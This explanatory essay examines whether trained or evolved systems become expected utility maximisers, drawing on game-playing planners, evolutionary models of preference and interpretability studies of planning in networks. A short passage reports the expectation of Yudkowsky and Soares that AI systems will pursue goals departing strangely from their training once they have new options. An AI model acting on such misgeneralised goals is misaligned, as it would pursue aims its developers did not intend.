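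Planning helped MuZero a great deal in Go but much less in Atari games, where scores rose only slightly with more planning and levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been too inaccurate for further planning to help. MuZero still played Atari well when it followed the network's first guess without comparing any moves, so training had built much of the benefit of planning into the network. But that training had itself used planning. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a similar network for Ms. Pac-Man with a method that uses no planning, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

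The planning loop is therefore the easy part to design. Engineers wrote it for all three programs, and much the same loop worked for chess, Go and Atari. The loop also needs knowledge, which engineers could write for chess but not for most other things, where search supplied it.

### Is AlphaZero an expected utility maximiser?

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero "estimates and optimises the expected outcome". This is almost the textbook definition of expected utility maximisation, with utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for a win, a draw and a loss. These utilities affect which moves it chooses. Suppose one move leads to a win 60% of the time, a draw 30% and a loss 10%, while another leads to a win 52% of the time and a draw otherwise. A program that maximised only its chance of winning would choose the first, but AlphaZero should choose the second, which has an expected utility of 0.52, against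 0.5 for the first.

AlphaZero also meets the stricter conditions set out earlier. It compares moves by their predicted results, which a long table of stored responses would not do. Its utility function is fixed and defined over states, since the rules determine the result from the final position. AlphaZero maximises only approximately, because it samples a small share of the possible continuations and v is an estimate. If the network overrates some kind of position, the program will steer towards it and lose. But strong coherence requires only approximate maximisation, and within chess AlphaZero comes as close to it as any capable system.

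This undermines one of DragonGod's reasons, which was that people can't even design an image classifier. MuZero's designers didn't need to know how to recognise what was on an Atari screen, because they trained a network to do it and connected it to a planner that they understood. MuZero doesn't refute the conjecture, because DragonGod accepts that people can write programs with a fixed goal for simple virtual environments. But the conjecture has to rest on other difficulties with rich environments.

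A capable expected utility maximiser is difficult to design partly because planning amplifies errors. Suppose each of a planner's options is really worth 50, but its estimates are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking of 10 options will seem to be worth about 65 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 82. The more options the planner compares, the more it overrates its choice. AlphaZero can correct such errors because it plays millions of games against itself and sees which ones it loses. A system that plans for a company or a country can't learn from millions of failures in the same way.

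### Whether a hybrid counts as design

Flint and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed whether design could replace search in AI. Flint pointed out that people designed nearly everything else they use, including aeroplanes and microwave ovens. Christiano agreed that this was a reason for hope, but replied that search was far outperforming design in AI. One participant thought the advantage of search depended on the part of the system. Go programs with some learned parts are far better than those with none, but MuZero, which learns its world model, is only somewhat better than AlphaZero, which has the rules built in. If the advantage of search is that small at the higher levels, engineers could design those levels without losing much performance. Flint found it helpful to see AlphaZero as a hybrid of search and design.

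Another participant objected that everything would then be a hybrid. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, has no written planner, but people wrote the algorithm that trained it. The first participant accepted this and said that, as far as anyone knows, only biological evolution is search at every level. The objector suggested that the deciding factor might be whether the written planner runs while the system is playing, but found it odd that removing the planner from AlphaZero would leave only search.

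This suggestion is the right one for DragonGod's conjecture. The algorithm that trained OpenAI Five doesn't determine how the finished network makes decisions, so the network might or might not compare the results of its actions. AlphaZero's planner was written to compare the results of its moves every time it plays, so we can know that AlphaZero maximises without understanding its network.

*Search versus design* also distinguishes useful parts from comprehensible ones. Anyone can use a network that recognises cats and dogs if they know that a picture goes in and a label comes out, but the network isn't comprehensible, because nobody can break it into parts with equally simple descriptions. Similarly, we know that AlphaZero's network takes in a position and gives an estimate of the result, but we don't know why it rates one position above another. So although engineers designed the maximiser,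 they didn't design how it judges positions.

Another participant described working on a general AI whose learning algorithm people would write by hand and understand completely. After reading a book, the system would contain a lot that nobody had put there, and it would still be very hard to make safe. Flint agreed that any good design would probably search for explanations and plans once it was running. So even if engineers designed an entire maximiser, they would no longer understand all of it once it started running.

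### Writing a goal for a learned world

In chess, the rules define what counts as winning. In a rich environment, the designer would have to write a utility function that the planner can apply to the futures its world model predicts. This is difficult with a model like MuZero's, which represents the future as lists of numbers. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the model to produce numbers that help predict rewards and good moves, and deliberately attached no other meaning to them. Nobody could write "the house is tidy" as a function of these numbers without first finding out what they stand for.

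MuZero avoids the problem by learning to predict its reward. Its planner maximises the predicted reward, but the prediction could be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Search would then determine what the system maximises, even though design guarantees that it maximises something. This seriously weakens the hope that a designed maximiser would have the goal its makers intended.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a more ambitious system of this kind in 2022. It has a trained world model and a planner that looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Engineers write one part of the cost, which training does not change, and a trained part estimates costs further in the future. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising a utility with the opposite sign, so a successful version would come close to the maximiser that DragonGod thinks nobody knows how to make. But the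 part engineers write still has to measure something in the learned model, which is as hard here as it is for MuZero. LeCun reported no experiments with the system.

### Language models that write the rules

Designers could also make the world model readable. Christiano was optimistic about design mainly because AI systems might do the designing, and could then use large amounts of computing power, as search does. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tried a small version of this in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain English and records of five games, and asked it to write a program that simulates the game. They tested the program's predictions against the records, and Gemini corrected the program until it passed every test or the attempts ran out. A hand-written planner then chose each move by running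 1,000 simulations with the program.

Their planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games, four of which they had invented for the test. In five of the ten games, nothing is hidden from the players, and the planner played each of these 200 times.

| Game | Planner's wins | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 |
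| A new variant of chess | 200 | 189 |
| A new variant of noughts and crosses | 182 | 0 |
| Noughts and crosses | 5 | 0 |

A player forfeited if it failed to make a legal move in the time allowed. Nearly all the wins at backgammon and the new chess were by forfeit, so they show that the planner kept to the rules but very little about how well it played. The other 195 games of noughts and crosses were draws. Connect Four and the new variant of noughts and crosses are better evidence for planning, because Gemini played legal moves in almost all of those games and still lost.

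Lehrach and colleagues also compared planning with amortised behaviour. They trained a neural network inside the simulated games, then had it play against the planner without doing any planning itself. The network lost all 200 games of Connect Four and 196 of 200 games of backgammon, but it had trained only against an opponent that moved at random, which was poor preparation. Of the four hidden-information games they tested, the network beat the planner in two and lost to it in two.

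The method failed at gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring. After 500 attempts, the code predicted only about three quarters of the game's steps correctly, and the planner did slightly worse than a player that moved at random.

Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee good play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concluded that accuracy on randomly played games does not show that a model is good enough to plan with. A rule that seldom matters in random play can decide a game between good players. If a rule comes up once in 2,000 random moves, a test on 250 moves has an 88% chance of missing it. A planner that uses the faulty model might then rely on moves the rule forbids.

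Still, written models solve part of the problem of writing a goal. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), which aims to get smaller language models to write this kind of code, has them put each player's payoff in a separate function. Reversing the sign of that function is enough to make the planner try to lose, whereas AlphaZero would need a newly trained network to play well for the opposite goal. This is a working example of the retargeting that Wentworth hopes for, at least where the planner doesn't depend on learned judgement about which positions are good.

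These systems are closer to design than AlphaZero is. People wrote the planner and can read the world model, and search produced only the language model that wrote the world model. But the rules of each game fit in a short text, and nobody could give a language model the rules of an economy or a hospital. Lehrach and colleagues leave even games with free-form text or pictures to future work.

### Choosing what training teaches

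Designers may have to work directly on trained networks when nobody can write down the environment. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) describes Goodfire's own proposal for doing this. The company studies the inner workings of neural networks, and wants to use what it finds to control what a network learns from each example. It calls this "intentional design", and stresses that it does not mean writing networks by hand.

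The essay gives the example of a text that solves simple sums in the style of a pirate. A network trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire's tools split the change that each text would make to the network into parts and attach a description to each. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate style. Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the network learns the style another way, but Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this.

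If this worked for goals as well as for styles of speech, developers could use search to build a capable system and still decide what it aims at. They might also find what the numbers in a learned world model represent, and write a utility function in those terms. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the approach, is a long way from either. It says its techniques can shape "relatively simple behaviors" and rewire small circuits, and describes specifying complex computations as a long-term goal. For now, the largest systems that engineers can deliberately make into expected utility maximisers are those with a goal they can write down or score automatically, and a world they can describe in code or let the system practise in millions of times.

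## What natural selection produced

Engineers can write a planner, but they depend on search for most of the knowledge about the world that the planner needs. Natural selection is the one form of search that everyone agrees has produced general intelligence, so the preferences of people and other animals are evidence about what search produces without a designer. Economists and biologists have modelled which preferences selection should favour. In some of their models it favours expected utility maximisers, and in others it favours animals that violate the axioms of expected utility. The result depends largely on whether all members of a population face the same risks at the same time.

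### From stored choices to utilities

An animal could in principle inherit a stored response to every choice it might face, a possibility Robson (2001) considers in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*. With 100 kinds of food, it would need the right choice for each of 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If it instead stored a number for each food and could compare two numbers, it would need only 100 entries. The argument that training favours planners because they are compact relies on a similar saving.

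Stored choices also fail when conditions change faster than a species can evolve. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, models this as a repeated choice between two slot machines that pay out food at unknown odds. If an animal's utility function rates each payout by the offspring the animal can expect from it, a simple rule of thumb based on these utilities adapts quickly to any odds, without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, Robson proves that any rule that does as well as possible whatever the odds must choose as if it had this utility function.

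The converse concerns only behaviour, so it does not show that animals compute utilities. Robson's survey describes more direct evidence from monkeys that preferred reward A to B and B to C. When the choice was between B and C, many neurons responded more strongly to the signal for B than to the signal for C. When the choice was between A and B, they responded more strongly to the signal for A, and their response to B matched their earlier response to C. The neurons' activity therefore depended on which of the two rewards was better rather than on each reward's value on a fixed scale.

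Robson compares this to a voltmeter, which gives a useful reading only if its range suits the voltage. Suppose an animal can tell only whether a reward is above or below some cut-off, and guesses between two rewards when both fall on the same side. It picks the worse of two random rewards 25% of the time if the cut-off is at the median, and 41% of the time if only a tenth of rewards exceed the cut-off. An animal that moves somewhere richer therefore does better if its cut-off rises. If it can distinguish many levels instead of two, its choices come close to those of an animal with a fixed scale.

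### Wanting food as well as offspring

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain why the number of descendants would work badly as a utility function, even though it is all that selection rewards. An individual has too few offspring to learn much by counting them, whereas an inborn preference draws on the experience of a great many ancestors. In their example, option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B has the odds reversed and averages 4/3. An individual that tries each option once, commits to the one that gave more offspring and tosses a coin after a tie will end up with B a third of the time. After it commits, it averages 14/9, or about 1.56, against 1.67 for an individual born with a preference for A. At those rates, the type born preferring A would have about four times as many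 descendants after 20 generations.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out when selection should favour such preferences. In their model, an individual can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. Accepting leads to reproductive success with probability p, and rejecting with probability q. The individual sees only noisy signals of p and q, and must interpret them all by the same rule because selection cannot equip it with a correct understanding of every situation. It gets a utility of 1 from success and y from eating itself, so it eats if y plus its estimate of p − q is above zero. A y of 0, which means caring only about success, would be best if the individual interpreted the signals perfectly, but some other y is almost always better if it doesn't.

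The best y makes up for whatever the individual fails to understand about food, rather than measuring how good food is. Similarly, people who like sex and know what leads to it need no separate desire for courtship.

Selection can also make the appeal of an option depend on what is in view. Suppose eating a steak adds 4 units of utility, and leaving one uneaten on the table subtracts 4. Someone with a steak in front of her gains 8 units by eating it. Someone deciding whether to hunt for one has only 4 to gain, because with no steak in view he loses nothing by staying at home. If each thinks the risks amount to 6 units, she eats and he stays at home. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that such temptation is useful, rather than an evolutionary error, if people judge the dangers of hunting more reliably than the danger of famine.

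This looks like the context-dependent values of shard theory, but the individual in the model still maximises expected utility, with the uneaten steak counted as part of the outcome. Samuelson and Swinkels assume maximisation and ask what goes into the utility function, so their model is not evidence that selection produces maximisers. It does show that selection for a single measure can favour individuals that care about many other things, when those individuals do not fully understand how their actions affect the measure.

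### Risks that everyone shares

In 1982 William Cooper and Robert Kaplan described a case in which selection favours leaving a trait to chance. Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, explains it with rabbits in a place where half the winters are snowy. A white population triples in a snowy winter and stays the same size in a snowless one, and a dark population does the reverse. Over five snowy and five snowless winters, either population grows by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. A population that is half white and half dark doubles every winter, so it grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

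Ordinary inheritance could not maintain the even mix, because every winter would shift it. The mix can persist if all the rabbits have the same genes and chance determines each one's colour as it develops. Cooper and Kaplan called this "adaptive coin-flipping".

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, studies what such shared risks mean for choices between gambles. Suppose each season is good with probability 0.7, and good or bad for everyone at once. Action A leaves 3 offspring in a good season and none in a bad one, and action B does the reverse. Always choosing A has the higher average, 2.1 offspring against 0.9 for B, but a lineage that does so dies out in the first bad season. If its members each choose A with probability f, a large lineage multiplies by 3f in a good season and by 3(1 − f) in a bad one. Its long-run growth per generation is

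(3f)^0.7 × (3(1 − f))^0.3.

| How often members choose A | Average offspring | Growth in a good season | Growth in a bad season | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 1.74 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| 99% | 2.09 | 2.97 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 2.10 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

Growth is highest when members choose A 70% of the time, which is also how often seasons are good. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, use the same example with odds of 60 to 40 and find the same match. They offer it as the solution to the old puzzle of why people guessing the tosses of a coin biased towards heads often guess heads at about the rate it comes up, although they would win more by guessing heads every time.

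The result depends on how many offspring the wrong action leaves. If it left 1 instead of none, the best share for A would be 90%. If it left 2, members would do best to choose A every time. The result also depends on everyone sharing the same season. If conditions varied independently for each individual, as they might with predators, about 70% of a large population that always chose A would do well in every generation, and the population would grow steadily by a factor of 2.1 per generation.

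An individual that prefers the 70–30 mixture to both A and B breaks the independence axiom. The expected utility of a mixture lies between those of the two options, so an expected utility maximiser can never prefer it to both. Robson found that selection may even favour a gamble that is worse for the individual. Suppose that in one gamble a single coin toss gives everybody either 1 or 4 offspring, while in a second each individual tosses its own coin for 1 or 3.5. Any individual has better prospects in the first gamble. But in the long run, a lineage that takes it grows by a factor of √(1 × 4) = 2 per generation, while one that takes the second grows by a factor of 2.25.

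The lineage still maximises an expected utility, if the utility of a season is the logarithm of the lineage's growth in it. This expected utility is 0.7·ln(3f) + 0.3·ln(3(1 − f)), the logarithm of the lineage's long-run growth. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that selection favours expected utility maximisers with logarithmic utility. Brennan and Lo, by contrast, say that standard expected utility theory cannot account for individuals that randomise. Both can be right in this example, because the logarithm applies to the growth of the whole lineage, while each member randomises individually.

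Grafen argues in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* that the individual is a maximiser too. He measures an individual's success relative to the rest of the population. When everyone chooses A 70% of the time, the average is 2.1 offspring in a good season and 0.9 in a bad one. Choosing A therefore has an expected relative success of 0.7 × 3/2.1 = 1, and choosing B has 0.3 × 3/0.9 = 1. The two actions are equally good, so an individual that randomises between them breaks no axiom. By this measure, individuals with the less successful trait lose nothing, whereas Cooper regards them as altruists who lose out for the good of the population.

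The same behaviour also fits a theory without expected utility. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011) describes a formula by the biologist John McNamara in which individuals count only their own offspring but distort the probabilities. The formula divides the probability of each kind of season by the population's average success in it. Since 0.7/2.1 equals 0.3/0.9, an individual in the example would treat good and bad seasons as equally likely. Okasha thinks this links evolution more closely to rivals of expected utility theory than to the theory itself. But Grafen's description is mathematically equivalent, so the choice between them depends on whether we count how everyone else has done as part of an outcome.

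It is less clear how much shared risk has shaped human preferences. Robson and Robalino describe a rival model by Robatto and Szentes, in which births and deaths happen continuously at rates that do not depend on age. In that model, shared risks are no worse than individual ones. The difference between shared and individual risks generally returns when fertility or mortality depends on age, as it does in people.

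Oprea and Robalino also provide some experimental evidence. Their subjects stacked up to 50 boxes and earned money for each, but got nothing if a randomly aimed laser hit the stack. Subjects took slightly less risk when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people, who all faced the same laser. That fits the theory, though some subjects may simply have disliked gambling with other people's money. To address this, Oprea and Robalino ran further versions in which subjects chose only for themselves.

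### Circular choices and the Allais choices

In 2007, the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed that selection can also favour choices that break transitivity when an animal's present options will still be there later. For example, an animal might live near two of the three feeding places below.

| Place | Chance that a predator kills the animal today | Chance that it starts tomorrow close to starvation | Chance that it dies if it has to feed here when close to starvation |
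|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4% | 0% | 50% |
| Y | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Z | 3% | 0% | 10% |

With X and Y nearby, feeding at Y carries a total risk of 1% + 10% × 50% = 6%, so the animal does better at X, where the risk is 4%. With Y and Z nearby, it can feed at Y and go to Z in an emergency. This lowers the risk of feeding at Y to 1% + 10% × 10% = 2%, which is less than the 3% at Z. With X and Z nearby, it does better at Z, where the risk is 3% rather than 4%. So the animal chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

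No utility function over feeding places fits these choices, although the animal consistently minimises its risk of death. As with the traveller choosing between New York and Boston, the conflict disappears if we divide the outcomes more finely, here by treating the same feeding place as a different outcome depending on which other place is nearby. Circular choices are therefore weak evidence that an animal lacks a fixed goal, unless we know what else the options affect.

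The best-known human violation comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in the early 1950s. In dollars, it involves two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function is consistent with both choices. In the first, each option includes an 89% chance of $1 million. Removing it from both options shows that, for someone who takes the certain million, 0.11·u($1 million) must be greater than 0.10·u($5 million) + 0.01·u($0). In the second, each option includes an 89% chance of nothing. Removing that leaves the same two quantities, but now the first must be less than the second. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman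 and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller sums in 1979. Of their 72 subjects, 82% took the safe option in the first choice and 83% took the riskier one in the second.

Okasha reports that rats break the independence axiom in broadly similar ways, and suggests that the human and animal violations have a common evolutionary origin. But shared seasons do not obviously explain the Allais choices, because each person's gamble is private and the models predict expected utility maximisation for private gambles. In his 2001 survey, Robson listed the Allais choices among the puzzles nobody seemed to have studied from an evolutionary viewpoint.

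### From genes to gradient descent

What an animal wants can be very different from what selection favours, as Yudkowsky argued in the 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Organisms carry out the adaptations that helped their ancestors reproduce, and do not pursue reproduction itself. For example, a taste for sugar and fat helped our ancestors find scarce calories. Many people now get too many calories but still have the taste, and ice cream satisfies it better than anything their ancestors ate. Someone whose aim was to spread her genes would hardly ever eat such food.

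Turner used the same point to argue against the idea that agents trained on reward will want reward. The point isn't evidence against agents having goals in general, since people who want ice cream can plan very well to get it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the comparison central to their 2025 book. People have invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy the taste for sweetness without serving the purpose it evolved for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to depart from their training in similarly strange ways once they have new options.

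Pope thinks they should instead compare gradient descent with how a brain learns in a single lifetime, because genes leave so much to learning. A taste for ice cream is then no surprise, because people who like it have usually eaten some, and their brains rewarded them for it.

Pope's comparison is closer, but it gives no more support to strong coherence, since shard theory holds that lifetime learning gives people context-dependent values. Yudkowsky and Soares need evolution mainly to show that search can produce something clever with goals other than the search's measure of success. One example is enough to show that, but we can't infer from it how often this will happen or how far the goals will differ.

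The economic models have explicit conditions, so they allow a more exact comparison. Suppose a reinforcement learning agent faces the good and bad seasons, with a reward of 3 for the right action. If it chooses A with probability f, its average reward is 0.9 + 1.2f, which is highest when it always chooses A. Such training usually aims to maximise average reward, and one bad season does not wipe out the agent, so the training does not favour randomising.

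By contrast, text prediction, the first stage in training a language model, usually uses a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the next word. Suppose "good" comes next 70% of the time and "bad" 30%, and the network gives "good" a probability of f. The average loss is then −0.7·ln f − 0.3·ln(1 − f). Apart from a constant, this is the lineage's expected log growth with the sign reversed, so it is lowest when f is 0.7. A model that picks each word with the probability it predicts will therefore randomise as the lineage does. Later training on reward pushes it towards the answer that scores best on average.

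The condition in Samuelson and Swinkels's model may apply less well to AI. Selection favoured a desire for food partly because early humans could not know how each meal would affect their descendants. Language models can think about reward before developers start training them on it, as Turner now accepts. The better a model understands how its actions affect its score, the less it would improve that score by having separate desires for the steps along the way. Developers may still create such desires by rewarding those steps directly, but otherwise human evolution is a poor guide to the values of systems that understand their own training well.

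## What gradient descent builds inside networks

Natural selection is only indirect evidence about AI, because developers train networks differently. Researchers can also look inside trained networks to check for planning. Most of the networks they have examined in detail are small or play a single game, but some results are clear.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

In *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Beren Millidge (posting as beren) distinguishes two ways of finding good responses. In direct optimisation, a system works out a response to its current situation, for instance by searching through possible moves. In amortised optimisation, the system does most of this work during training, so each later response requires little computation.

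A commenter on the post describes a language model and a second model that rates its answers. The language model could write, say, 100 answers to every question and keep the one with the highest rating, which is direct optimisation. Developers could instead train it until its first answer usually gets a high rating. This is amortised optimisation, and it takes about a hundredth of the computation per question once training is over.

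A chess planner needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas an amortised player has to be trained on millions of games. With more computing power, a planner can find moves unlike any it has made before. Millidge expects an amortised system to stay closer to its training examples, and therefore to be safer. He thinks shard theory describes amortised systems, while older worries about machines like AIXI concern direct optimisers. He expects advanced AI to combine direct and amortised optimisation, as people do when they handle familiar tasks by habit and think hard about new ones, though he is very unsure.

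One objection is that developers would use extra computing power to give an agent more experience. That experience might then include the dangerous solutions a planner would have found, and the amortised agent would learn them too. This is a good objection to the claim about safety, but the distinction between planners and amortised agents still holds.

One way to test which kind of optimisation a network uses is to change the world or the goal after training. If someone moves the exit of a maze, a network with stored routes will still head for the old exit, whereas a planner that can see the new one will go there. The result isn't always this clear, because a good general rule can also work in new cases, and a planner can fail if its predictions are wrong.

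The second approach is to look for the plan itself. Researchers train a probe, a simple formula for predicting a fact, such as the move a player will make after its next one, from the activity inside the network. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it, so researchers also alter the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

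### Networks that gamble almost perfectly

In an early DeepMind study, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with agents that make the best possible use of their evidence. They trained small networks with a memory on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. In the gambling tasks, a network had 20 pulls to divide between two slot machines. The machines' payouts changed between episodes, so the network had to learn which machine was better while earning as much as it could.

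Suppose a player knows that one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of pulls, and thinks every payout rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for another. She expects 50 cents a pull from the second machine, so with one pull left the first is better. With four pulls left, she does better by trying the second machine first, because she can stay with it if it pays and switch to the first if it doesn't. Her expected total is then about $2.43, against $2.40 from the first machine alone.

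A Bayes-optimal agent gets all such trade-offs right. It updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises expected reward. Mikulik and colleagues found that their trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents.

The researchers also compared what the two kinds of agent kept in memory. From a network's internal state, they could reconstruct the optimal agent's state well enough to get nearly the same outputs. Reconstructing a network's state from the optimal agent's worked less well, because a network may be in different states when the optimal agent is in only one. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, since only the totals matter, but a network may not be. Even untrained networks often had states that matched the optimal agent's fairly well, probably because a large random network keeps a trace of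 all its inputs. The match in outputs is therefore better evidence than the match in states.

These results are evidence against the view that gradient descent never produces networks that behave like expected utility maximisers. They don't show that the networks compared expected rewards, because an agent could play optimally using a lookup table. With machines that either pay or don't, the agent only needs to know how often each has paid and failed to pay. At most 8,855 combinations of these counts can arise before the last pull, so a table of that length would be enough. Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks with known optimal solutions, and left open what training produces when the optimal solution is unattainable.

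### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play it well without being given a planner or an explicit model of the game. Each level was an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The agent trained on 250 million moves, and its network ran three rounds of computation before each move.

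Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might store two facts about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Using probes, they could predict both facts much better from the network's activity than from the board itself. When drawn as arrows, these directions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

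The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, its plans became more accurate during the 15 extra rounds of computation. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the time the plans appeared.

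The researchers then altered the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and added patterns to the network's activity that marked the short route as unused and the long one as the path to take. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried random patterns of similar strength.

| Layer altered | Agent takes the long route | With random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random patterns |
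|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent still solved these levels, so the researchers had changed how it pursued its goal without changing the goal. It also adapted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, which never happened in training, so it could not have been relying only on a store of fixed routes.

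The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples rather than measurements. The network also suits the game unusually well, since its internal layout matches the grid and it can repeat the same computation. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban levels vary so much that stored solutions are nearly useless, so the result fits the exception Vendrov made for random mazes.

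### Chess with and without look-ahead

A year earlier, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They removed its hand-written planner and examined only the network that suggests moves. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

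For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position that affected Leela's choice of move. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced its activity for one square with the activity from the changed position. The square where the player's second move would land was especially important. Replacing its activity at the tenth of the network's 15 layers lowered the chance of the correct move by as much, on average, as a fall from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the other squares, excluding the one that had been changed and the one where the first move landed, the effect was like a fall from 50% to 37%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

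Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela compares several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues did not test, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that the network's learned expectations about good moves can override its look-ahead.

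Leela's developers trained this version of the network on the results of an earlier version's hand-written planner, so it did not discover all this from wins and losses alone. Gradient descent seems to have copied part of the planner's method into the network, along with its choices.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, showed how well a program can play chess without a planner at play time. They had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each of 15.3 billion possible moves, and trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. Their program gets a prediction for every legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

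The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with its planner (95.6%). The program could not have memorised most of the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

In positions that were easy to win, the program would predict a chance of winning close to 100% for several moves, so it would choose among them more or less at random. It might begin one way of giving checkmate, switch to another, and eventually draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. A planner that searched for a route to checkmate and followed it would not have this problem.

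This result doesn't contradict the one about Leela. Jenner and colleagues point out that the two networks are similar in design and strength, so the second may also look ahead internally. Only the program's knowledge of where each move leads is amortised. The program still compares its options by their predicted results, using a rule that people wrote, so it is more than a simple table of moves and meets one of the conditions for an expected utility maximiser.

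In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network to imitate Stockfish's choice of move. They removed certain kinds of position from the training data, such as those with three white queens, and tested the network on them.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
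|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Pieces start in a shuffled order | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Up to 15 white knights, with two to four rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network had clearly learned the rules, but its skill was much more closely tied to familiar positions than its grasp of the rules was. The drop for shuffled pieces slightly overstates this difference, because many opening moves are about equally good. In full games that began with shuffled pieces, the network adapted somewhat but was weaker than programs that search.

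Mészáros and colleagues also tried Horde, a version of chess in which Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Stockfish can't play Horde either, because Black's aim is not checkmate, so the researchers had to use a version with Horde's rules built in. A system's failure after its goal changes is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't plan, unless it has some way to learn the new goal.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

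Language models produce text one fragment at a time, so it was unclear whether they ever prepare for words further ahead. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. For example, if the first line ended in "night", a feature for "light" might become active.

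Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the feature for the planned word and activated one for a different word. The model ended the line differently only when they made these changes at the line break. So the model had selected the rhyme there and used it later.

Later studies suggest that this ability is real but limited. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict definition of planning, which requires a planned word to influence both its own appearance and the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In some models, removing the feature for the later word changed the earlier one. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large models rarely planned far ahead.

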